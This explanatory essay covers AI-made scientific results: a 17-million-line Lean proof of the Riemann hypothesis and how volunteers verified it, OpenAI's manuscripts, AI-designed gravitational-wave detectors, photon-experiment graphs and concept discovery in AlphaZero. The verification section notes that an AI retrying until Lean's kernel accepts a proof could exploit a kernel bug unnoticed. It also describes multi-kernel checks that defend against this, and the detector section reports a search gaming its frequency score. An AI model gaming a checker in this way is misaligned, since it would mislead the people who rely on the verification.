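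Mathematics largely avoids this bottleneck, because a computer can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. But Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on a system for proving theorems, foresees "proof indigestion", as AI produces results faster than people can review them. His colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next.

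## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by computer and not yet understood

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program called the kernel can check every step. No paper came with it. A day later the people who maintain Lean and its library confirmed that the proof was correct. Tests of claims about enzymes and new materials are slow and sometimes ambiguous, but this one was fast and decisive. Even so, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from start to finish.

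### What the hypothesis states

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. Aaronson (2026) describes an easy version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each whole number x above 1 were prime by chance, with probability 1/ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm, a number near a million would have about one chance in 14 of being prime. Adding up these probabilities predicts about 78,627 primes below a million. There are 78,498, so the prediction is off by 129. According to the hypothesis, the error in predicting the number of primes below N never grows much faster than the square root of N, which is 1,000 when N is a million.

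Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. It says that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros have real part ½, which puts them on one line in the complex plane. Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes up to n, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave of size roughly n^0.6, which eventually becomes far larger than the square root of n. Earlier in the autumn, AI had proved that no zero lies more than 3/8 from the line, which limits the error in estimating the count to roughly n^(7/8). For n = 10^16 that is 100 trillion, whereas the full hypothesis limits the error to roughly 100 million.

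The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which concerns primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers ending in 3. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that mathematicians often use "generalized" for broader families of functions, which the proof does not cover.

### Six weeks with Claude

Alpöge had worked on mathematics with Claude for months, and Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof without his extensive guidance. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline for the proof itself covers about six weeks, from a result OpenAI released on 6 October to 16 November. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in about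 2035.

The proof starts from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for a similar problem in finite number systems. His method shows that an equation has few solutions by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a fivefold zero at every solution, there are at most 20 solutions. The ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to a million, the chain has about a thousand links.

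Alpöge says he chose the direction by combining two ideas that had worked on a simpler problem, and that Claude then outpaced him. He writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

Alpöge also had prose versions of the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he said they ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 20 pages a day, reading them would take about 34 years. Alpöge considered such a document unfit to publish and released only the code.

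### How Lean checks a proof

A very simple theorem and its proof take three lines in Lean:

```
theorem chain (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a = b) (h2 : b = c) : a = c := by
  rw [h1]
  exact h2
```

The first line contains the statement that, for any whole numbers a, b and c, if a = b (an assumption labelled h1) and b = c (labelled h2), then a = c. The second line uses h1 to replace a with b, which leaves b = c to prove. The third line proves this using h2. If someone typed h1 there instead, Lean would reject the proof, because a = b is a different claim.

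Lean expands these instructions into a longer record of every logical step, and the kernel checks the record against fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone knows why it works. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that the word "sorry" makes any goal disappear, because Lean treats it as a placeholder for a proof to be supplied later. Anyone judging a finished proof must therefore check that no "sorry" remains, which is easy to do. Volunteers found none in Alpöge's files.

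### Buzzard's four questions

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posed four questions for judging such code. They matter most when an AI system wrote the code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answered them one by one.

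Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor point out in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a certificate doesn't guarantee that a formal statement means what you think it means. Buzzard gives the example "if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ", which looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it, because Lean's whole numbers include 0 and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. A mistake that turns a hard theorem into an easy one is more dangerous, because a machine can then prove the easy one.

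The Riemann hypothesis was relatively safe in this respect because people had written the formal statement before anyone had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added it to Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement correctly excludes the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, because including them would make it false. Other statements are much harder to formalize. The Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the important ones. So even a purely mechanical check of a proof depends on people being able to read the statement.

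The code also has to compile, which means Lean must process all of it without errors. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had 13 million lines. He declined to vouch for it until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Alpöge's files took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, according to the Chinese news article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). Dozens of people still compiled them within a day, and all obtained the same raw proof.

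Code can compile but prove a different theorem from the one named in its title. For example, a file somewhere in the 17 million lines could redefine the zeta function as something simpler. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib. A program called *Comparator* and a second, independent tool then found that this statement was identical to the theorem Alpöge had proved.

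Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers published an analysis of one such bug in August 2026, and Aaronson notes that earlier bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1. That equation would be enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because multiplying both sides by the difference between a zero's real part and ½ shows that the difference is 0, so every zero is on the line. An AI system that keeps trying until the kernel accepts its proof might find such a bug without anyone intending it to, and no person would notice it among millions of lines.

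The best protection is to use several kernels, since an exploit that works on one will probably fail on another. Independent checkers written in different programming languages accepted Alpöge's proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. The volunteers ran these checks on an exported copy, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

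The joint statement expressed "full confidence" in the proof, but according to Maier, a few of the longest runs had still not finished the next morning, including part of the main Comparator check. The unfinished runs soon mattered much less, because a much shorter proof of the same theorems passed the full set of checks, with six kernels, on 26 November (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

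People wrote nearly everything that made this check persuasive, including Lean's rules, the statement in Mathlib and the four questions. In this sense the case is a success for a human method that machines are very good at following. The method is also unusually hard to game. The referees in the society of 936 agents could not tell honest papers from flawed ones by their text, but a kernel's verdict does not depend on how convincing a proof sounds. It also does not depend on whether the proof explains anything, so a model that only has to satisfy the kernel need not write proofs that people can understand.

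### Is an unintelligible proof still a proof?

Alpöge was involved in three results that became public on the same day. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranks them by how "digested" they are. He puts a proof about the Euler equations for idealised fluids first, because people can read it. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe real fluids, comes second. Its strategy is clear, but it still needs a proper write-up. The Riemann proof comes last because it exists only in Lean. On this view, understanding is a matter of degree, and a proof can move up the ranking as people work on it.

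Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which will "probably take years". Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who compiled the code independently, told Scientific American that the proof was a human triumph and that he couldn't wait to dig into its details (reprinted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

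In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede question whether there is a proof to celebrate, arguing that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, mathematicians had to grasp the ideas that make a theorem true in order to prove it, and others could then take up those ideas. A proof also gave readers a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since they could in principle check the proof themselves.

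De Toffoli and Duede admit that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. The usual explanation for why they are still reliable is that someone could, in principle, write them out formally. That explanation makes formal proof the ideal, and by that standard Alpöge's code is better than a journal article. De Toffoli and Duede reply that the large number of AI-generated formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider that ideal.

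Anyone with a large enough computer can check the Lean proof without taking Alpöge's word for it, though they have to trust the checking programs. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, calls this an appeal to authority. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but says he doesn't know that they are true until he has studied them himself. By that standard, mathematicians also use many human-proved theorems without knowing that they are true. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of journal pages, and few people have read them all. But some mathematician understood each part of that proof, whereas no human had read large parts of Alpöge's when he released it.

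The main reply to De Toffoli and Duede is that the proof settles the question. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and those that need only the versions Alpöge proved now hold without that assumption. Volunteers have already used the proof without needing to know why the hypothesis is true. They combined it with existing Lean code to obtain Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be for every number above 5,040.

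People may also be able to extract ideas from the proof. According to Torres, two number theorists, Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano, have discussed what these ideas could lead to. "Empty" therefore seems too strong, although De Toffoli and Duede are right about what is missing. Most number theorists already believed the hypothesis, so they hoped a proof would show them why it holds. De Regt and Dieks ask whether people can see a theory's consequences without doing the full calculation. By that criterion, the work of understanding why the hypothesis holds had barely begun.

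Another worry is that people may never do this work. In September, Tao (2026) wrote that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters don't need the solution, so much of the problem's value lay in what mathematicians would learn by solving it. OpenAI announced a solution five days later. *After Math*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), asks whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess. The early response to the Riemann proof is mildly reassuring, since people began trying to read it within hours.

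### What people have managed to read

The outline came first. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three steps:

- Number theory supplies an upper bound on certain sums over primes, valid throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line.
- Analysis shows that a zero to the right of the line would eventually break this bound, so there are none.
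- The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

Specialists can follow the second and third steps fairly easily. Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, which contains the chains of theta lifts.

Other volunteers tried to shrink the code. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Deleting code that the final theorem never uses removed only about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled.

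On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published a complete rewrite that he and his colleagues had made with Claude. He said little about the method, but described expanding all the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplifying it, and packing it up again. This exposed repetition that the boundaries between files had hidden. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and people gave direction and advice.

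| Text | Length | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original, 20 November | About 17.4 million lines | The complete proof, with almost no comments |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | An account in classical terms that rests on 13 unproved hypotheses |
| Sernau's readable edition, 25 November | About 300,000 lines of code | The complete proof, with documentation and a guide to reading it |
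| Sernau's compact edition, 25 November | About 76,000 lines of code | The complete proof in as little code as possible |

The compact edition is about 230 times shorter than the original and compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary computer. Jay scales down from 250,000 pages to estimate that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of mathematics. The estimate is rough because compact code packs more into each line.

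Anthropic's resources may not have been essential. An outside developer with a $100 ChatGPT plan said they had already covered about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines when Sernau's version appeared. If the rest had been no harder, the whole proof would have taken about 50,000 lines.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that a proof's size, not counting material in a shared library, is a good measure of how hard it is to understand. A proof that refers to "groups" needn't define them again, and readers who know about groups can think in larger steps. The Riemann proof has shrunk, which supports the idea that a machine's first version may be far longer than necessary. But the edition meant for people has about four times as much code as the compact one, even without its documentation, so past a certain point, shortening a proof apparently makes it harder to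 read. Letovsky allows that there may be other criteria besides size.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used Claude and two other AI tools to write a guide to the proof in the style of classical number theory. The guide grew from 164 to 265 pages in a day. It works through the simplest case in full and derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses in classical terms but does not prove it. Readers can follow the proof's overall structure but have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest parts.

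As of 26 November, no mathematician had read all of Sernau's version, and it had no accompanying paper. Still, Alpöge had correctly expected the proof to become much simpler very quickly. After five days, it was much closer to being readable than Aaronson's "years" might suggest, though people could have a short, readable proof and not yet understand it.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford also posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. Masullo's draft was unfinished, and Vakil had posted it a year earlier than planned, so it would be unfair to judge human mathematics by it. People could rely on Alpöge's proof, but they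 could not read it as they could Masullo's.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had released its results in a more familiar form, posting 722 manuscripts on 6 October with results on 372 problems. Its models had spent an average of about three hours on each result. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Because of a sign error, OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean code.

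Lean code does not always mean that a computer has checked a paper's main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise. Buzzard had no reason to think that the remaining code would fail his tests, but as of mid-November nobody had run those tests systematically.

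The written proof and the Lean proof can also be different arguments. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen and summarised by Torres, shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written one. When a model translates a proof into Lean, it can repair a faulty step or take another route, so the kernel may have verified a different argument from the one people read. Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written proof, but the problem will arise for every readable account of it, including Rubinstein's.

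### Proofs that people and other models rewrote

The best-known result in OpenAI's release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximation than the standard ones is out of practical reach. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Claims she needed were scattered throughout it, citations were often irrelevant, and the proof centred on a new recursive construction that she called "some alien craziness".

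Some of this was bad writing, which another model could fix. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, relays a report that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one, and asks why OpenAI hadn't done this itself. A rewrite can gather the scattered claims and remove the irrelevant citations, but it can't make a strange construction familiar. Moshkovitz suspected that there might also be a proof using a more natural construction. If she is right, people may eventually understand the theorem through a different proof from the machine's.

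*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a case in which human experts did the rewriting. Khanna, Putterman and Song published a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, and that they had verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it. The problem had been open for decades, but the best earlier method was almost as fast, so the result is valuable mainly for what people can learn from the proof.

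Aaronson also describes two proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day, both of a conjecture about algebraic computation. Both came with papers as well as Lean code. A day later, he could already say that both seemed to compress a computation in some highly non-trivial way and then apply diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field. So experts can recognize the approach in some machine proofs. It seems to help when the proof is short, comes with a paper, and has a central technique that experts already know.

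## Detector designs nobody could explain and chess ideas that could be taught

A design for an instrument lists parts and settings but, unlike even a 17-million-line proof, doesn't include the reasons it works. Physicists had to look for those reasons themselves when a search program designed detectors for gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that reach Earth when black holes or neutron stars collide. The program found designs that should outperform the best human ones, but after half a year of study the physicists still could not explain the general idea behind them. They had understood some of the group's other machine-made designs almost at once. In chess, researchers went further and taught a program's ideas to some of the world's best players.

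### Searching for a better detector

LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves in 2015, splits a laser beam and sends it down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. Mirrors at the ends reflect the light back. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which alters how the returning beams combine.

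Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, looked for better ways to arrange a detector's lasers, mirrors and beamsplitters (which reflect part of the light and let the rest through). The number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the number of elements. By their count, there are 225 ways to place three mirrors or beamsplitters after a laser, and 3,420 if you also choose where to put two light detectors. With eight elements there are more than a billion. Each arrangement also has distances, reflectivities and other settings that can vary continuously.

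The group made it possible to choose between arrangements by adjusting numbers. They simulated a grid of cells, each with a beamsplitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so a program can turn the grid into many different instruments by changing the mirrors' settings. One of these is Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings, and a five-by-five grid has 463.

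The search program, called Urania, starts from a pool of thousands of designs, many of them random. It runs about 1,000 searches in parallel. Each search picks a design, favouring the better ones, changes it slightly and then adjusts its settings step by step to raise the score. Any improved design replaces the one it came from. Other routines remove parts that make no difference. Together, the searches took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, or roughly 170 years on a single processor.

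In simplified form, the score is:

score = total of log(sensitivity) across the target frequencies − penalties for too much laser power

Sensitivity is how strongly the instrument responds to a wave compared with its noise. The penalties rule out designs in which intense light would distort the optics or damage the light detectors. Urania's designs also had to stay within practical limits, such as distances of at most four kilometres and mirrors weighing between 10 grams and 200 kilograms.

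The program calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies. When the group used fewer, Urania found designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at only those frequencies. This was another case of Goodhart's law, and the problem was easy to correct because the physicists could see what had gone wrong.

The sensitivities came from Finesse, an open-source simulator for this kind of instrument. Krenn and Champion point out that people can verify such designs with tools that don't depend on the program that found them. Finesse is such a tool, since it wasn't part of Urania. But Urania used it to score designs throughout the search, so a flaw in the simulator could have influenced the designs without showing up in their scores. The 2023 preprint reports no check with a second simulator. Verification with Finesse alone is much weaker than the check on the Riemann proof, where several independent kernels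 agreed.

The main search left out some physical effects, including thermal noise, which comes from random motion in the mirrors' coatings. When the group simplified some of the designs and calculated this noise, it was unacceptably high, and they had to optimise these designs again with longer distances between the mirrors. They also changed the dimensions slightly to mimic manufacturing errors, and found that readjusting the lasers usually recovered most of the lost sensitivity. All of this evidence comes from calculation, and a real detector could fall short for many other reasons.

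As a baseline, the group took Voyager and optimised more than 50 of its settings for each target. A design that beats this baseline should therefore have a better arrangement, not just better settings. The preprint usually gives the number of such designs as 50, although its breakdown by target adds up to 59. The best design for studying neutron stars just after they merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the baseline. It could detect the same event 4.1 times as far away, and because volume grows with the cube of distance, it would detect about 69 times as many events. The best design for supernovae would detect nearly four times as many as the baseline.

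The paper appeared in *Physical Review X* in April 2025. According to *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, a few of the designs could become upgrades to existing observatories if tests go well. Rana Adhikari, one of the three physicists, gave a more modest estimate for LIGO itself in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. He said LIGO would have been 10% to 15% more sensitive if it had used these ideas from the start.

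### How much of the designs people understood

Krenn and Champion write that after six months the group could compute the designs, by hand or with software, but "failed to understand why they worked". Yet the 2023 preprint explains three simplified designs in some detail, and Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that months of effort had revealed the trick behind one design. The most likely explanation is that the physicists understood particular mechanisms but not a general principle that would have led them to the designs.

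The group first had to simplify the early designs, which Adhikari described as a mess, with no symmetry or beauty. They set one mirror after another to let through as much or as little light as possible, and kept each change if sensitivity hardly fell. They removed unnecessary spaces in the same way, shortened others, and then optimised what was left.

Most of the designs that Adhikari's team examined feed light into the arms from the sides, whereas LIGO splits a single beam at the corner where its arms meet. One general-purpose design needs only two 36-watt lasers, compared with Voyager's single 152-watt laser. It also has an extra three-kilometre loop in which light circulates before reaching the detector. The team concluded that the loop probably reduces quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

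The supernova design contains mirrors that weigh only 10 grams, light enough for the laser beam to move. Krenn and colleagues proposed that this motion amplifies the signal. To test this, they gave the simulated mirrors infinite mass so that light could not move them. The signal was about a thousand times stronger with movable mirrors than with fixed ones, while the noise was only slightly higher. The test is good evidence for their explanation because it removed the proposed cause.

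The design for neutron stars was harder to explain. To get a version simple enough to understand, the group gave up half the sensitivity. The simpler instrument should still be about twice as sensitive as the baseline, but understanding it doesn't explain why the original was twice as sensitive again. Unlike the first two designs, a good part of this one is not yet understood.

New designs may soon arrive faster than people can study them. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the slow simulator. The network proposes designs, the simulator checks them, and the results improve the network. According to the abstract reproduced in Kavli Institute's *Kavli Affiliate* (2025), this method finds better designs in hours than direct optimisation finds in five days.

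### Photon experiments as graphs

Mario Krenn's group had earlier used computers to design experiments with entangled photons. Entangled particles share a single quantum state, so the results of measuring them are linked, however far apart they are. In 2017 the group published a new way to produce entangled photons, called entanglement by path identity, after studying a solution a computer had found.

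The idea uses two crystals that can each turn laser light into a pair of photons. Both photons in a pair vibrate horizontally if they come from the first crystal, and vertically if they come from the second. The crystals are lined up so that photons from either one leave along the same two paths. If a single pair appears, and nothing anywhere records which crystal it came from, the pair is in a combination of "both horizontal" and "both vertical". That combination is entangled, although neither crystal produces entangled photons by itself.

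Scientific American appears to describe the same discovery. Krenn's program, MELVIN, had found a way to create complex entangled states that seemed impossible, and he first assumed the program had a bug. He eventually recognised a type of arrangement physicists had devised in the early 1990s for much simpler experiments. Once the group understood it, they could generalise it immediately.

The group later built Theseus to make such solutions readable by drawing them as simplified graphs. Suppose an experiment has four detectors, a, b, c and d:

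```
a --- blue --- b
|              |
red           red
|              |
c --- blue --- d
```

Each line represents a crystal that can send one photon to each of the two detectors it connects. The colour represents a property of the photons, such as the direction in which they vibrate. The experimenter keeps only the runs in which two pairs appear and every detector receives exactly one photon.

You can work out what this experiment produces without writing down any quantum mechanics, by looking for sets of lines that touch every letter exactly once. The two blue lines do this, as do the two red lines. A blue line and a red line never do, because they meet at one corner and leave another without a photon. The four photons must therefore be all blue or all red, and since nothing records which, they are in an entangled combination of both.

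A program would usually start with more lines than this square has. It might start with a blue and a red line between every pair of detectors, which makes 12 lines. Four detectors can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each pair can use either colour, so there are 12 combinations (3 × 2 × 2), half of which mix the colours. The program adjusts the strengths of the lines until the experiment produces the desired state, then removes lines as long as the experiment still produces it, until only the square and its two combinations are left.

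The square also suggests what to try next. It uses two of the three ways to pair the detectors. The third way joins the opposite corners, so adding two green diagonals gives an entangled combination of three possibilities, provided the photons have a property that can take three values. A fourth possibility can't be added as long as each pair of detectors has only one crystal, because there is no fourth way to pair the detectors. This is the kind of insight de Regt and Dieks had in mind, since it comes from seeing the structure and not from a full calculation.

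The graph is readable because every line has its own physical meaning and the answer comes from counting. Gravitational-wave detectors are less suited to this treatment because their performance depends on the exact values of many lengths, masses and reflectivities, which interact differently at each frequency. The group drew the layout, but people can't tell from the drawing alone how well the instrument will work.

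A later program, PyTheus, also uses graphs. According to Quanta Magazine, Krenn's student Sören Arlt used it to look for a way to entangle two photons that had never met. Physicists had known one method since the early 1990s, but the program's solution looked so different that Krenn was convinced it was wrong. The solution was in fact simpler than the known method and used an idea from another area of optics. The group confirmed with a separate mathematical analysis that it should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

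### Looking for new ideas inside AlphaZero

Theseus changes the form of a result so that people can read it. Another approach is to look for an idea inside the machine and teach it to people by example. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first reported doing this with the chess program AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The account here follows the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

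Research on chess networks gave reasons to expect both familiar and unfamiliar ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in the program, although it had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a different chess network, but with 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers.

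AlphaZero's network turns each position into long lists of numbers, one for each layer. One of the layers that the group studied has 16,384 numbers. Before it moves, the program also explores many possible continuations, or lines, and prefers one of them. The group looked for a direction in the space of these numbers that separates the preferred line from a rejected one. Mathematically, they looked for the list v that satisfies:

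minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at each step of the line

Here z⁺ is the network's internal state in the preferred line, and z⁻ is its state at the same step of the rejected line. The product v·z multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. Suppose each state has only three numbers, with z⁺ = (2, 5, 1) and z⁻ = (2, 1, 3). Then v = (0, 1, 0) gives 5 for the preferred line and 1 for the rejected one, so the second number may represent something the program's choices tend to increase. In practice, v·z⁺ has to exceed v·z⁻ by some margin, because otherwise a v of all zeros would satisfy every condition.

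Minimising the total size of v makes most of its entries zero, so v picks out as few features as possible. The group compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different points, so that v was less likely to reflect an accident of one comparison. They also reversed the inequality to find things the program avoided. The method assumes that an idea corresponds to a single direction, and would miss ideas the network stores in a more complicated way.

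To find advanced ideas, the group used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker one. Most of the directions were probably still useless or already familiar, so the group applied two filters.

The group first tested whether each idea could be taught to another network. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the idea. The group trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to show how much improvement would come from any good teaching material. They kept only ideas for which the first student learned faster. This stage, including the requirement for a suitable student, removed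 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was for novelty. The group ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and checked which set could better reconstruct v. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games did better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so out of every 1,000 directions, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The test is limited because a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in recorded games.

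### Four grandmasters and 103 answers

The group then tried to teach the ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player first solved puzzles based on three or four ideas, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were called or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

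| Player | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle shows the kind of idea they had to learn. The grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where it attacked Black's knight. In the main line, Black advances a pawn to drive the bishop away. The bishop retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen, but the pawn's advance has weakened the position of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better game. This would normally be a bad trade, and here it would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

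The player who studied this idea solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues could describe the idea only loosely, as a way of using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces, and warned that their description might not capture it fully. People can apparently learn to use an idea that nobody can describe well. This fits with how chess coaches have long taught, using sets of themed puzzles.

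The evidence is weak, however. All four players improved, but they improved on only eight of the 13 ideas, did worse on two and showed no change on three. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per idea after the lesson. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because the counts for the 13 ideas imply at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

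There was also no control group. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random, which helps, but with only four puzzles per idea in each round, the last set could well have been easier. The players may also have learned something more general, such as that the answer to a puzzle in this study is usually a strange quiet move. The researchers mention this possibility but think it's less likely for players who always search for unusual ideas.

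A fairer test would have shown other strong players an equal number of AlphaZero's lines from random positions. The group made this comparison with the student networks, but it is harder to make with people because very few players are good enough and the four in the study had limited time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

### A machine that teaches

Krenn and Champion think scientists should learn from machines much as they learn from colleagues, by asking for explanations instead of examining neurons. They therefore propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain its own discoveries, or those of other systems, at a level people can follow. It would draw diagrams, find other examples of the same principle, answer questions and set exercises to check what the student had understood. It would also have access to physics software, so it could calculate an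 example instead of making one up.

They doubt that looking inside a more powerful system would be enough, because it may rely on more memory and calculation than a human brain can manage. The chess study suggests that inspection and teaching can work together. Schut and colleagues found the ideas by inspecting the network and taught them with examples that would have been hard to choose without the inspection. Their study didn't include a conversation with the system, but they suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejected them.

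The "translation layer" that Matthew Carter proposes would work on a larger scale, between whole communities. Carter wants machine findings stored where people can question them as well as read them. Preprint servers and databases such as UniProt, which covers proteins, do part of this job, but they weren't designed for the volume AI systems could produce. The systems that explain findings would also help people decide which ones to follow up.

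Carter also proposes that researchers study how the concepts used by communities of AI scientists change over time. For example, a group of agents might start sorting materials by a new property and then write all their later results in terms of it. A translator that handled one paper at a time would have to explain the property each time, while one that had followed the community could explain it once. The proposal is only an outline, and Carter doesn't say how anyone would check a translation.

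### Which research tasks to hand over

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, start from the assumption that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human scientists. They ask what people should still do in that case. Their answer is that one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world together, and to pass that understanding on, so that they can decide for themselves what to do with it. This leads to a test with two parts:

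- Human understanding: AI may take over a task only if scientists, as a community, can still explain the results, defend them and argue against them without its help, and don't lose the skills this requires.
- Human direction: accountable people must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human goals.

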